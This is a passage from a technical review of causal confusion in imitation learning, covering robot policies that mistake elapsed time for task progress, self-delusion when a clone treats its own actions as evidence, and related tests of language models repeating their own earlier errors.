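How much a policy copies its last action also depends on the kind of network. Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, applied a version of the predictability test to robot arms on three simulated tasks. Policies trained by ordinary regression were again more predictable than the expert. Diffusion policies, which refine random numbers into a sequence of actions, had the opposite fault. Their actions depended on the previous ones 10 to 100 times more weakly than the expert's did, measured by the ratio of prediction errors.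 Some of this difference may come from the randomness in how they choose actions.

Torne and colleagues' remedy was therefore almost the opposite of using the adversary. They trained the policy to reconstruct its past actions as well as predict future ones, which brought its dependence on past actions close to the expert's and raised success rates. An expert's actions do depend on earlier ones. For instance, a person who has chosen to pass an obstacle on the left must stick to that choice. A clone can go wrong by depending on its past either more or less than the expert does. In *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths*, Agarwal, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that a longer memory need not hurt if there are enough recordings and the network is suitable.

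## The robot that counts time as progress

A robot that has to pick up a cube three times and then press a button needs a memory to know when to stop, because the table looks almost the same before the second pick as before the third. In *Is Your Robot's Memory Just a Clock?*, Zhang and An (2026) tested policies with a memory on tasks like this. They found that the policies relied on elapsed time, which was a good guide to progress in the demonstrations. When the robot stood still for a few seconds, it pressed the button too early. Zhang and An call this phantom progress.

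### A memory of 32 frames

The tasks, from *RoboMME* (Dai, Fu and colleagues, 2026), use a simulated robot arm. In PickXtimes, the arm has to pick up a cube and put it on a target between one and five times, then press a button. In SwingXtimes, it has to hold the cube and swing it from one target to another and back, up to three times, then press the button. A scripted program supplied 100 successful demonstrations of each task. An average PickXtimes demonstration lasts 538 steps, or about 27 seconds.

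The main policy in the study is π0.5 with an added memory of 32 camera frames. The frames are spaced evenly from the start of the trial to the present, so they are 10 steps apart at step 310 and 20 steps apart at step 620. Each frame has a time stamp, the number of the step it comes from. Across 16 tasks, this memory raised average success from 17.9% to 44.5%.

### Harmless pauses

In some trials, Zhang and An made the robot hold still twice, for five seconds each time. Nothing on the table changed, so a policy that counted repetitions would have carried on afterwards. In other trials, the robot rolled its wrist back and forth for the same length of time. They also repeated both kinds of trial while keeping the frames from the interruptions out of the robot's memory and preventing the time stamps from advancing.

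Successes in 50 trials:

| | PickXtimes | SwingXtimes |
|---|---|---|
| No interruption | 47 | 44 |
| Two pauses | 16 | 10 |
| Two pauses, hidden from memory | 45 | 47 |
| Two wrist fidgets | 16 | 10 |
| Two wrist fidgets, hidden from memory | 46 | 45 |

The hidden trials rule out the physical interruption as the cause. With pauses, the robot pressed the button too early in all 34 of its failures in PickXtimes and 36 of the 40 in SwingXtimes. Its 16 successes with pauses in PickXtimes all came in trials that required one repetition, where the first chance to press the button is the right one. In the 34 trials that required more, it succeeded 31 times without pauses and never with them.

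Two half-second pauses had no clear effect, but two 1.5-second pauses cut success to 24 and 21. Short stops at random moments, adding up to about eight seconds per trial, cut it to 20 and 17. Real robots make stops like these when they wait for a slow planner or an operator. But all the trials were in simulation, and the study doesn't measure how often real robots pause unexpectedly.

### Why elapsed time predicts the count

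Zhang and An tested how well the step number alone predicts how many repetitions have been completed in a demonstration. At each step, they predicted the count that was most common at that step in other demonstrations. The prediction was right at 89% of steps in PickXtimes and 80% in SwingXtimes, compared with 47% and 42% for always guessing the single most common count.

Demonstrations by people can also have such a steady pace. In two collections of recordings of people controlling real robots, the same method was right at 92% and 93% of steps in demonstrations with three repetitions. It was right at only 62% of steps in a more varied set.

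The demonstration program pressed the button because it had finished the repetitions, which took a predictable amount of time. Elapsed time was therefore a nuisance correlate, meaning that it predicted the button press without causing it. Because the demonstrations contained almost no idle stretches, a policy that relied on elapsed time did as well in training as one that tracked the repetitions.

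### Changing the clock and nothing else

A correlation in the demonstrations doesn't prove that the policy uses it. Zhang and An tested whether it did by multiplying every time stamp in the memory by the same factor, without changing the frames or adding pauses.

The policy's usual timing lets us predict what it will do if it relies on the stamps. In uninterrupted PickXtimes trials, it typically pressed the button at step 279 when the task required one repetition, step 424 for two and step 579 for three. Suppose the task requires three and the stamps run 1.5 times too fast. After two repetitions, the clock reads 1.5 × 424 = 636, past the usual time for three, so the robot should stop early. If the stamps run at half speed, the clock reads only about 290 after three repetitions, close to the usual time for one, so the robot should carry on after the third.

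Both predictions held. With the fast clock, successes in PickXtimes fell from 47 to 18, and all 32 failures were early presses. With the slow clock they fell to 24, and in 23 of the 26 failures the robot went past the required number of repetitions. The slow clock uses only numbers that also occur in training, so unfamiliar inputs can't explain its effect. The evidence from SwingXtimes is weaker. The slow clock reduced successes from 44 to 20, but the fast clock reduced them only to 37, a drop that could be due to chance.

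The false speeds that Tang and colleagues gave VAD were hard to interpret because almost any change to a policy's inputs can make it fail. Here, changing the clock speed should make a policy that relies on the timestamps fail in a predictable direction, stopping too early with a fast clock and too late with a slow one. A policy that ignored the timestamps wouldn't show this pattern.

Longer pauses also tested whether the policy counts the pauses as one extra repetition, whatever their length, or responds to how long they last. Two 15-second pauses add 600 steps, so after a single repetition, the elapsed time already exceeds the usual time for five. In trials that required at least three repetitions, a version of the policy that Zhang and An trained themselves pressed early 36 times, 34 of them after at most one repetition. In a second set of trials, all 29 early presses came after one repetition.

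### A false cue without a feedback loop

The gas-pedal clone produces its own false cue, because pressing the pedal makes the car gain speed. The robot's false cue is elapsed time, which increases whatever the robot does. A five-second pause puts the clock five seconds ahead of the robot's progress, and the gap stays at five seconds because no feedback loop amplifies it. The harm comes from one wrong decision to press the button, which ends the trial.

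The failure also requires something that makes the false cue differ from the real one. For the gas pedal this was a hill or a stronger engine, and here it is a pause. The policy didn't create pauses by itself; in 850 uninterrupted trials, the arm never stood still for more than two steps in a row. A policy's own mistakes could still make it overestimate its progress, since a missed grasp takes time without advancing the task. But overestimating progress doesn't cause more missed grasps, so the error doesn't reinforce itself.

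### Removing the time stamps

The obvious cure is to train the policy without time stamps. Zhang and An trained two networks that differed only in whether the memory included them. These are their successes in 50 trials:

| | PickXtimes, stamps | PickXtimes, no stamps | SwingXtimes, stamps | SwingXtimes, no stamps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No interruption | 41 | 42 | 48 | 47 |
| Stamps 1.5 times too fast | 19 | 44 | – | – |
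| Two pauses | 17 | 21 | 10 | 14 |
| Two pauses, hidden from memory | 38 | 44 | 38 | 46 |

The network without timestamps counted just as well and, as expected, wasn't affected by the fast clock. But pauses harmed its performance nearly as much as that of the network with timestamps.

The reason is that a pause also takes up room in the memory. After 450 steps of work and 200 steps of pauses, the 32 frames are 21 steps apart, and about ten of them show the robot standing still. To find out what was harmful about this, Zhang and An changed the contents of the memory directly:

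- Replacing every pause frame with the last frame from before the first pause made no clear difference (17 and 13 successes), so it didn't matter what the still frames showed.
- Filling the same number of slots with copies of ordinary frames, without any pause, did little or no harm (38 and 48). The loss of real frames therefore wasn't the problem either.
- Inserting two blocks of identical frames, again without a pause, did more harm the larger the blocks were. With two still frames in total, success was 45 and 47, but with twelve it was 24 and 23.

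It remains unknown exactly which feature of the still frames the network relies on. Zhang and An also trained a simple linear model to estimate elapsed time from the network's memory features. It explained about 90% of the variation, even though the memory contained no stamps. This shows that the features contain information about elapsed time, but not that the policy acts on it.

Networks can store information that hardly affects what they do. In *Present but Not Remembered*, Liao and Cao (2026) used interventions and found that the vision-language-action models they studied store recent images, but that these images affect the robot's action only when the current image is almost completely lost.

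A smaller experiment by Zhang and An shows how a memory test can mislead without such interventions. A light blinks up to five times, and the robot must then press a button the same number of times. Their policy succeeded in 24 of 50 trials with the light visible and 23 with it hidden. In the demonstrations, more blinks took longer, so the robot could get the number from the length of the wait alone. When every wait lasted 50 steps, the policy succeeded in 6 trials, five of which required five presses, the number whose usual wait was closest to 50 steps. The policy's ordinary success rate was below the 60% minimum that Zhang and An had set in advance, so they treat the result as exploratory.

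### Training with pauses

If the demonstrations included pauses, time would no longer predict progress as well. Zhang and An therefore added one to three pauses, each lasting 1 to 30 seconds, to the history in 80% of the training examples. They made each pause by repeating a frame while the time stamps advanced.

In trials without pauses, the network trained with pauses succeeded 24 times in PickXtimes and 19 times in SwingXtimes, compared with 32 and 46 for a network trained on the same machine without them. In trials with pauses, it succeeded 25 and 10 times, compared with 16 and 11 for the other network. Pauses therefore no longer reduced success in PickXtimes, but mainly because the network trained with them was already failing more often in trials without pauses.

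The network trained with pauses still managed single repetitions, but it could no longer count reliably. In a separate set of 40 PickXtimes trials that required at least two repetitions, it succeeded in 7, compared with 35 for the network trained without pauses. Zhang and An suggest that the earlier network had relied on time to count, and that training with pauses removed this cue without replacing it. They came up with this explanation after seeing the result, and they don't rule out slower learning or a crowded memory. Training with fewer, shorter pauses preserved more of the counting but did no more to prevent early presses.

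This approach is also harder in practice to extend from pauses to movements that achieve nothing. Repeating a recorded frame gives a realistic pause, but replaying a recorded movement would also show the objects moving again, so the data would show a real repetition of the action.

### A memory that advances with events

The harm from interruptions depended on how the memory's contents were selected. One design that Zhang and An tested keeps the parts of images where pixels change. In PickXtimes, pauses reduced its successes from 39 to 30, and fidgets, which change many pixels, reduced them to 21. Another design, which records sub-goals in words, succeeded 46 times without interruptions, 48 with pauses and 47 with fidgets, but it almost never succeeded in SwingXtimes under any conditions.

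Two policies from other research groups fit this pattern less well. Both add to their memory at every step, but pauses in PickXtimes cut one policy's successes from 50 to 7 and the other's only from 50 to 47.

Zhang and An then changed how their own policy's memory was indexed, without retraining the network. A program looks for stretches in which the robot leaves a position and returns to it without grasping or releasing anything, while the rest of the scene stays the same. It reduces each stretch to a single frame, shortens long periods of stillness, and renumbers the remaining frames, so the time stamps count retained frames instead of seconds.

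With this event index, success under pauses rose from 17 to 34 in PickXtimes and from 10 to 30 in SwingXtimes. When the pauses were hidden completely, success was 38 in both tasks. When the robot grasped at empty air and returned to its starting position, the index raised success in SwingXtimes from 13 to 43.

The index can miss real progress when the robot returns to an earlier position, as it does when it places a cube, rises, and comes back down to pick it up again. In one set of 150 uninterrupted PickXtimes trials, using the index reduced the number of successes from 139 to 120, partly because the robot repeated steps it had already completed. The index also recovered little of the loss caused by short random stops. The program's success supports the researchers' diagnosis more than it provides a working remedy, because the program uses signals from the simulator and looks for exactly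 the kind of interruption the researchers created.

Some tasks do depend on time. In one task, the robot had to move an object at a set moment, and hiding a pause from its memory made it late in all 50 trials.

*AGM* (2026) describes a related false cue, a memory that records attempts as achievements. If the robot misses a grasp and the memory counts it as done, the mistake persists, and the robot can do worse than it would with no record of progress. The paper proposes a fixed list of sub-goals with a pointer that advances only after a check confirms that the robot has physically achieved the current one. This method succeeded in 100% of PickXtimes trials.

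### Key frames

Mark, Liang and colleagues (2026) argue in *BPP* that robots learn false cues from long histories because the demonstrations cover too few of the possible histories. The number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length. If each remembered moment could look ten different ways, a sequence of five moments could look 100,000 different ways. The researchers trained on only 200 to 250 demonstrations for each of their main real-robot comparisons. Once the robot makes a mistake that the demonstrations don't contain, its history is unlike anything in training.

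One of their experiments suggests that teaching the network the right quantity isn't enough. A simulated robot had to enter a seven-digit password, and the researchers trained the network to predict both its next action and how many buttons it had pressed. The extra training made the count more accurate on new expert recordings. But when the network controlled the robot, it reduced the count's accuracy from 86% to 18% and the share of digits entered correctly from 56% to 19%.

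The Big Picture Policies method reduces the history to a few key frames. About once a second, it sends images from the robot's wrist cameras to a vision-language model with a yes-or-no question, such as whether the robot has just picked up a mug. The first frame in each run of "yes" answers becomes a key frame. The policy receives the key frames and the current images. The vision-language model takes three to five seconds to answer, so training leaves out key frames from the last three seconds.

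Mark and colleagues compared this with three other policies on a real two-armed robot. One uses Torne and colleagues' method, which trains a policy to reconstruct its past actions.

| Task | Current images only | Evenly spaced past images | Past images and reconstructed actions | Key frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a key in one of six drawers | 11% | 0% | 0% | 33% |
| Move two handfuls of marshmallows, then press a button | 40% | 25% | 35% | 65% |
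| Swap two mugs | 0% | 5% | 40% | 60% |
| Unstack and restack a puzzle (partial credit) | 6.5% | 21% | 52% | 56% |
| Average | 14.4% | 12.8% | 31.8% | 53.6% |

More data can also help. In the mug task, the policy with evenly spaced images got worse at first as the researchers added demonstrations, but it caught up with the key-frame policy once it had enough of them.

A pause produces no new key frame, so this kind of memory should be less likely to count time as progress, although Mark and colleagues didn't test it with pauses. It can still count a failed attempt as progress. In the marshmallow task, the vision-language model sometimes counted a drop as a success when the gripper was empty, and the robot pressed the button too soon. The instructions encouraged this error because they told the model to answer "yes" if the gripper was open above the bowl and had been closed before, which can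 be true even when no marshmallows fall.

### Workspace Models

Dashora, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Workspace Models*, use a vision-language model only during training. Their method has four steps:

1. A vision-language model finds the important events in the demonstrations, and a second model marks the relevant objects in the images.
2. An encoder reads the history up to each moment and compresses it into a single list of numbers, the workspace token.
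3. A decoder tries to reconstruct the marked pieces of the images from this token alone. Training the two together forces the token to retain what the models marked as important.
4. The researchers freeze the encoder and train a policy on the latest tokens and the robot's own position.

The finished robot doesn't have to wait for a vision-language model. Planning its next movements took 49 milliseconds, compared with 41 for a policy without a long memory and 200 to 302 for one with key frames. Its average success rate across three simulated tasks and one real one was 91.5%, compared with 66.8% for the key-frame policy. Dashora and colleagues built that key-frame policy themselves, inspired by BPP but using a different vision-language model, so these results aren't a direct comparison with the published BPP system.

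The key-frame policy usually remembered correctly but moved less precisely. When it had to open the drawer that contained a cube, for instance, all its failures were errors of movement, such as missing the handle. Moderate random variation in the timing of the key frames during training improved success, which suggests that the policy had otherwise learned to rely on exact timings.

The workspace encoder might have a similar weakness. It receives every frame's position in time, and the simulated demonstrations again came from scripted programs. When the task was to drop exactly five cubes into a bowl, elapsed time could therefore predict the count. Dashora and colleagues didn't try pausing the robot.

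## The model that takes its own actions as evidence

An expert may know something that the recordings don't show. *Deconfounding Imitation Learning with Variational Inference* (Vuorio, de Haan and colleagues, 2022) describes drivers who have heard the weather forecast and slow down on icy roads, even where the ice is invisible. In recordings of these drivers, high speed is good evidence that there is no ice, and a clone with a memory can learn to use that evidence. But the clone doesn't have the forecast, so when it drives, its own speed is not evidence about the ice. If it is going fast, it may treat this as a sign that the road is safe and keep going fast.

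*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) calls errors of this kind self-delusions. The ice is an unobserved confounder. The clone doesn't receive this real cause as an input, so it can't switch to it from a nuisance correlate, as it could in the brake light case.

### The prize and the frog

Ortega and colleagues explain the error with a small puzzle. One of two boxes holds a prize and the other holds a frog, with equal probability. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. Let Θ be the box with the prize, A the box that someone opens, and O what they find:

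Θ → A, Θ → O, A → O

Suppose an observer who doesn't know Θ watches the expert open box 1. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the prize is in box 1 is

P(Θ=1 | A=1) = (1 × ½) / (1 × ½ + 0 × ½) = 1

The 1 is the probability that the expert opens box 1 when the prize is in box 1, and the 0 is the probability that the expert opens box 1 when the prize is in box 2. An observer who sees the expert open a box can therefore predict a prize with certainty and will always be right. A network trained on recordings of the expert learns the same predictions. It gives each box a probability of one half before the expert acts, and predicts a prize with certainty once the expert has opened a box.

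Now the network has to open a box itself. It gives each box a probability of one half, so it picks one at random, say box 1. If it then treats this choice as the expert's, the calculation above gives a probability of one that the prize is in box 1. The same would have happened with box 2. But because the pick was random, the network finds the frog half the time.

Treating the action as an intervention removes the arrow from Θ to A. The imitator opens box 1 with some probability q, which is the same wherever the prize is, so

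P(Θ=1 | do(A=1)) = (q × ½) / (q × ½ + q × ½) = ½

The probability of finding a prize is then 1 × ½ + 0 × ½ = ½, which is correct for a random choice.

The recordings alone don't show which calculation to use. Suppose a stagehand waits until someone chooses a box and then slips the prize into it, so the arrow runs from A to Θ. The recordings would look the same, with a prize in every opened box, but now the imitator would be right to expect a prize in whichever box it chooses.

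### A wrong guess over several rounds

In the puzzle, the frog exposes the mistake immediately, but the mistake can last when results depend partly on chance. Ortega and colleagues' second example is a gambling machine with five arms. The best arm pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knows which arm is best and pulls it 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. The imitator doesn't know, so it averages the expert's rule over the arms that might be best. If an arm has probability p of being the best, the imitator pulls it with probability 0.1 + 0.5p.

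Suppose the imitator pulls arm 3, which isn't the best, and wins nothing. A failure is three times as likely if some other arm is the best (0.75 against 0.25), so the result counts against arm 3 by a factor of 3. But if the imitator treats the pull as the expert's, the pull counts in favour of arm 3 by a factor of 6 (0.6 against 0.1). Together, they double the odds of arm 3 against each other arm. If the imitator treats the pull as an intervention, only the result counts. The table shows what happens if arm 3 keeps failing:

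| Failed pulls of arm 3 | Probability that arm 3 is best, pulls treated as evidence | Chance of pulling it next | Probability that arm 3 is best, pulls treated as interventions | Chance of pulling it next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 33% | 27% | 7.7% | 14% |
| 2 | 50% | 35% | 2.7% | 11% |
| 3 | 67% | 43% | 0.9% | 10% |
| 4 | 80% | 50% | 0.3% | 10% |

When a pull does pay out, the odds rise by a factor of 18 instead of 3. So every pull makes its arm look better, whatever the result, and that makes another pull of the same arm more likely. As with a loop gain above 1 in the gas-pedal car, an early accident can grow. In general, the two ways of updating are

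pulls as evidence: P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) · P(a | θ) · P(o | θ, a)

pulls as interventions: P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) · P(o | θ, a)

The only difference is the factor P(a | θ), the probability that the expert would have chosen this action. Without it, the imitator learns from the effects of its actions but not from the actions themselves.

Ortega and colleagues print three runs of 20 rounds for each method. When the imitator treated its own pulls as evidence, one run settled on the best arm, one pulled a wrong arm 19 times, and one pulled another wrong arm 14 times. When it treated them as interventions, all three runs pulled the best arm in eight or nine of the last ten rounds. But the printed runs are more repetitive than they should be under the stated probabilities. Even an imitator that was certain about an arm would pull it only 60% of the time, as the expert does, so 18 pulls in a row would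 have a probability of about 1 in 10,000. The runs are therefore better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

How much harm the extra factor does depends on the expert and the environment. Vuorio and colleagues varied the randomness of both in the same gambling task. An imitator that treated its pulls as evidence matched the expert only when the expert's choices were more random than the payouts. The harm is greatest when the expert is decisive and the results are noisy, because the recorded actions are then much more informative than their effects. Ortega and colleagues note that the error is negligible when the observations reveal what the expert knew.

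### Factual and counterfactual error signals

Ortega and colleagues' remedy is to train the imitator on histories that contain its own actions:

1. Draw a value of Θ at random, and show it to the expert but not to the learner.
2. Let the learner give a probability to each possible action and draw its own action from these probabilities.
3. Ask the expert what they would do at this point. The learner's penalty is −log of the probability it gave to the expert's answer. Then discard the answer.
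4. Carry out the learner's action. The learner predicts the result, and its penalty is −log of the probability it gave to what actually happened.
5. Add the learner's action and the result to its memory, and return to step 2.

The penalty in step 3 is a counterfactual error signal because nobody carries out the expert's answer, whereas the penalty in step 4 is factual because it concerns something that happened.

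In the box puzzle, suppose the learner opens box 1 in 1,000 training games. It finds a prize in about 500 of them, so predicting a probability of one half gives the lowest average penalty. On the gambling machine, suppose the history is one failed pull of arm 3. If the expert made that pull, the expert pulls arm 3 again in 27% of cases. If the learner made it, the expert would pull arm 3 next in only 14% of cases. The right prediction therefore depends on who acted, even though the two histories look identical. The learner learns the 27% figure from training on recordings and the 14% figure from the counterfactual signal.

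The procedure closely resembles DAgger, but DAgger was meant for a clone that makes errors in unfamiliar situations, and it helps less when the clone predicts the expert perfectly. The fault here remains even with perfect prediction and unlimited recordings. The procedure also demands a lot of the expert, who must know the hidden information and answer at every step of the learner's runs.

Recordings can't replace that person, even if they include every possible sequence of actions and results. Suppose a recording shows the expert opening box 2, but the learner picks box 1. The recording doesn't show what the learner would have found. The training program could switch to a recording in which the expert opened box 1, but all of those have the prize in box 1, so the learner would always find the prize. In 2021, Ortega and colleagues wrote that learning such a policy from recordings alone was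 an open problem that requires assumptions about the confounder.

### Inferring what the expert knew

Vuorio and colleagues' method doesn't need an expert who answers questions. It estimates the hidden information from the way the world responds to actions, then clones the expert with that estimate as an extra input. There are three networks: an inference model that reads the history and estimates the hidden variable, a dynamics model that predicts the next state from the current state, the action and the estimate, and a policy that chooses an action from the state and the estimate. Training alternates between two stages:

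1. The imitator acts in the environment. The inference and dynamics models learn from these runs, with the aim of predicting each next state.
2. The inference model estimates the hidden variable for each of the expert's recordings. The policy then learns by behaviour cloning to predict the expert's actions, given these estimates.

In the first stage, the imitator chooses its actions without access to the hidden variable, so the actions contain no information about it. The inference model can learn only from the actions' effects. On an icy road, for instance, it could learn to detect ice from a slight skid, and the policy could learn from the recordings that drivers go slowly on roads where cars skid. The method is called variational inference because it estimates the variable with a probability distribution fitted to the data in training, instead of calculating the distribution exactly with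 Bayes' rule.

Vuorio and colleagues also prove that recordings alone can be enough under strong assumptions. The hidden variable must stay the same throughout each recording, and every action must occur infinitely often in every state. An imitator could then work out from each recording how its world responds and how its expert acts. It could compare its own experience with those worlds and give more weight to the experts whose worlds responded in the same way. Real recordings rarely come close to meeting these assumptions. If drivers always slow down on ice, their recordings don't show what happens to a fast car there, so the practical method needs the imitator to explore.

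The researchers first tested the method on the five-armed machine, with 100 rounds per run. An ordinary clone with a memory closely matched the calculation that treats pulls as evidence, and did much worse than the expert when it chose for itself. The new method closely matched the calculation that treats pulls as interventions, although it took longer to train.

They then used three simulated control tasks in which the expert had information that the imitator lacked:

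| Task | What only the expert knows | Result of the new method |
|---|---|---|
| LunarLander (landing a spacecraft) | Whether the controls for the left and right engines are swapped | Matched or came close to DAgger |
| HalfCheetah (a two-legged runner) | The target speed | Matched or came close to DAgger |
| Ant (a four-legged robot) | The location of the goal | Matched or came close to DAgger |

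In HalfCheetah and Ant, the imitator received noisy hints, such as whether it was running too fast or too slowly. The new method clearly beat ordinary cloning overall, matching DAgger in two of the tasks and nearly matching it in the third. The ordinary clones had unlimited fresh recordings, so they didn't fail for lack of data. GAIL, which had done well on Hopper when the previous action was visible, beat ordinary cloning in LunarLander but did worse in the other two tasks.

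Vuorio and colleagues added randomness to the environments to make the expert's actions more informative than their effects, so the results don't show how common the problem is elsewhere. The method also doesn't teach a clone to recover in situations the recordings never cover. Their driving example is difficult for the method because ice comes and goes along a road, while the method assumes that the hidden variable stays fixed during a run. Letting an untrained imitator explore icy roads would also be dangerous.

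### A language model that continues from its own guess

A language model learns to predict the next word of existing text, and each word it produces becomes part of its next input. Ortega and colleagues therefore expect self-delusion here too. Suppose a user supplies the first and third words of a text and the model supplies the second. To predict the fourth, the model should calculate

P(x₄ | x₁, do(x₂), x₃)

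but training on human text teaches it P(x₄ | x₁, x₂, x₃), in which the second word is evidence of what its writer knew. A conversation can have either party's words at any point, so a model would have to learn both versions of every word. With only two possible words, there are 8 histories of length three, but 64 if each word can be either an observation or an intervention.

*Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a purely predictive model that doesn't know who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". Suppose there are 20 equally likely candidates, and people who name an author in the training text are right 95% of the time. Once the name is in the text, the model treats it as if one of those people had written it and gives Maxwell a probability of 95%, although the guess had only a 5% chance of being right. It then continues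 as if Maxwell were the author.

Douglas and colleagues tested a small network on a game with a padlock that has 15 switches. Ten switches have the same correct setting in every game, and the correct settings of the other five are random. The network was trained on recordings of experts who knew the whole code, so it predicted that the lock would open once it had set the last five switches, even though those settings were guesses. The researchers then retrained it on its own games, with the failures labelled as failures. A measure of its false confidence, which is zero for correct predictions, fell from 1.39 to 0.18. Its success rate barely changed, from 16.3% to 17.1%, because retraining gave it no information about the code.

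Current chatbots are not pure predictors, because developers train them further on chosen responses and often on their own output. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, found that this changes how models process their own text. They had five chat models answer the same 20 prompts, then gave each model all the answers to read. Every model was more confident about the next word when reading its own answers than when reading another model's. Llama 3.1 70B showed no such difference before this further training. A chat model therefore has some of the information it needs to treat its own words as interventions. The experiments don't show that it uses the information this way, and being more confident after its own words could even make it harder for the model to abandon a mistake. G. and Lindsey didn't test agents that mix their own text with documents and tool output.

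A model can also repeat mistakes when there is no hidden fact to infer. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Sinha, Arun and colleagues gave models a list of words with a number for each, then named one word per turn and asked for the running total. Everything the models needed was in the text. The researchers replaced the models' earlier answers with histories containing a chosen share of errors, and scored each new step separately, so that carrying forward a wrong total didn't count as a new error. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. This was true even of models with over 200 billion parameters, which were almost perfect after an error-free history.

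Here a past error can be evidence that the writer is careless and will probably make more mistakes, though it can't be evidence about the numbers. That would make the effect closely related to self-delusion. Qwen3 models trained by reinforcement learning to reason before answering were unaffected, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this training rewards success instead of likely continuations. They also found that the models didn't refer back to their earlier answers while reasoning, so the models may simply have avoided the misleading evidence.

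### Tests of copying and repeated errors

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) ran the closest test to the five-armed machine in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*. They gave Gemma 2 models a text version of a gambling task with ten buttons and a history of random presses in which the last press was repeated up to 100 times. The model with 2 billion parameters chose the most frequent button 96% of the time, regardless of its reward. The model with 27 billion did so only 14% of the time, but it tended to stick with the best button it had already tried instead of exploring. Schmied and colleagues compare the small model's behaviour to the copycat problem and suspect that it comes from training on human text. Further training by reinforcement learning led the models to explore more. Because the test measured only which button a model chose, it can't distinguish self-delusion about which button is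 best from a habit of repetition.

*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) finds that models often leave an error uncorrected in their own output but correct the same error when someone else presents it, as we would expect if self-delusion were the main reason for repeated errors. The paper's measure of this gap averages 64.5% across models. Forcing a model to continue with a word that signals a correction shrinks the gap by 89.3% on average, so models are often able to correct their own errors. A pure predictor would also respond this way, since in human text such a word is evidence that the writer has noticed a mistake.

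*Pigeonholing* (Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller difference between the effects of the model's errors and the user's. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were shown wrong answers, either as the model's own earlier replies or as the user's suggestions. Accuracy on spatial reasoning fell by an average of 37% with the model's supposed errors and 39% with the user's. On programming problems that each model had failed at first, the drops were 36% and 45%. A user's suggestion is a real observation, and it may be reasonable to give it some weight. These results therefore fit a general tendency to follow whatever is in the text better than a specific confusion about who acted. But on controversial questions, the models changed sides more often to match their own supposed earlier reply (28%) than to match the user (18%).

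Repetition made the problem worse. In tests of three small models, accuracy fell by 10–42% after one wrong answer and by 24–62% after five. This resembles the growing odds in the gambling example, except that the researchers supplied all the errors, so the models' own errors weren't feeding back into their later answers.

Nam and colleagues also trained small models by reinforcement learning on conversations with planted errors, rewarding them for the right answer. As in counterfactual training, the history contained a wrong action while the error signal came from the correct one. When the planted errors appeared as the model's own replies, accuracy was 43% higher than after ordinary reinforcement learning. But the gains didn't always carry over to conversations where the models had to recover from their own real mistakes.

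## What the cases share, and whether the fault is causal or statistical

In every case so far, a clone relied on something that predicted the expert's action without being the reason for it.

| Case | False cue | True cause of the expert's action | Do the clone's own actions drive the cue? | What exposed the failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas pedal | Speed just gained | Gap between desired and actual speed | Yes | A slope or a stronger engine |
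| Brake light | Light that shows the previous action | Pedestrian ahead | Yes | Letting the clone drive |
| Stopped car | Speed of zero | Red light or obstacle | Yes | A clear road after a stop, mostly in an unfamiliar town |
| Copycat policy | Previous action | The scene, such as the colour of a traffic light | Yes | A moment when the right action changes |
| Robot's clock | Elapsed time | Number of repetitions completed | No | Pauses and altered time stamps |
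| Own actions as evidence | The clone's earlier choice | A fact that only the expert knew | Yes | A wrong first guess followed by noisy results |

In every case except the robot's clock, the false cue is a trace of the last action. Pressing the pedal causes acceleration, and braking turns on a light or lowers the speed. These traces reliably predict the expert's next action in recordings, but they mislead a clone once it is in control, because the last action was its own instead of the expert's.

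Researchers largely agree on this pattern but disagree about how to explain it. De Haan and colleagues treat it as a failure to identify causes, while Spencer and colleagues treat it as a statistical problem, in which feedback takes the clone into situations that its training data covered poorly.

### The objection to the causal reading

De Haan and colleagues named the previous situation and action as the confounder in their 2019 experiments. Spencer and colleagues reply that those experiments contain no true confounder, because the clone observes everything the expert's action depends on. They use a standard test, which says that the inputs s and the action a are unconfounded if

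p(a | do(s)) = p(a | s)

The two sides are partly discussing different quantities. In the brake-light recordings, the driver brakes at 95% of the moments when the light is on, but would brake at only 10% of them if a faulty circuit controlled the light, so the light on its own fails the test. The image as a whole passes if a pedestrian is in view at exactly the moments when the driver brakes, because the driver then brakes whenever the pedestrian is in view, whether the light is on or off and regardless of what controls it.

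A clone that recognised pedestrians perfectly would make no errors on those recordings. Training favours the light, which is wrong 1% of the time, only if the clone's recognition of pedestrians is wrong more often than that.

Spencer and colleagues conclude that plain cloning would find the expert's rule if the network could represent it and unlimited recordings covered every situation. They attribute cloning's failures to limited data or a network that can't represent the expert (model misspecification). The remaining errors are concentrated in a few situations, and feedback keeps returning the clone to them.

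They also reran cloning on standard simulated tasks, with 25 expert runs per task, longer training and different networks. These are some of the average rewards:

| Task | Expert | Clone | Clone that also sees the previous action |
|---|---|---|---|
| MountainCar | −99.6 | −107.8 | −105.4 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,515 | 4,388 | 4,338 |
| Walker2D | 5,496 | 5,349 | 4,451 |
| Ant | 4,186 | 3,353 | 2,919 |

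De Haan and colleagues found that including the previous action hurt performance on MountainCar, among other tasks. In the reruns it did not, which suggests that the earlier result depended on the amount of data and training. The drops for Walker2D and Ant are small compared with the variation in reward. The reruns are weaker evidence about the other 2019 tasks because they include no results with the previous action for Hopper or the Atari games.

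### Three regimes

Spencer and colleagues divide imitation problems into three regimes:

- **Easy:** the network can represent the expert's rule, so enough data reduces its error to zero.
- **Goldilocks:** the network can't match the expert exactly, but the expert at least occasionally visits every situation that the clone will reach.
- **Hard:** the network can't match the expert, and the clone reaches situations that the expert never visits. Avoiding compounding errors then requires asking the expert for more answers, as DAgger does.

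For the Goldilocks regime, they prove that

J(clone) ≤ J(expert) + T·C·u·e

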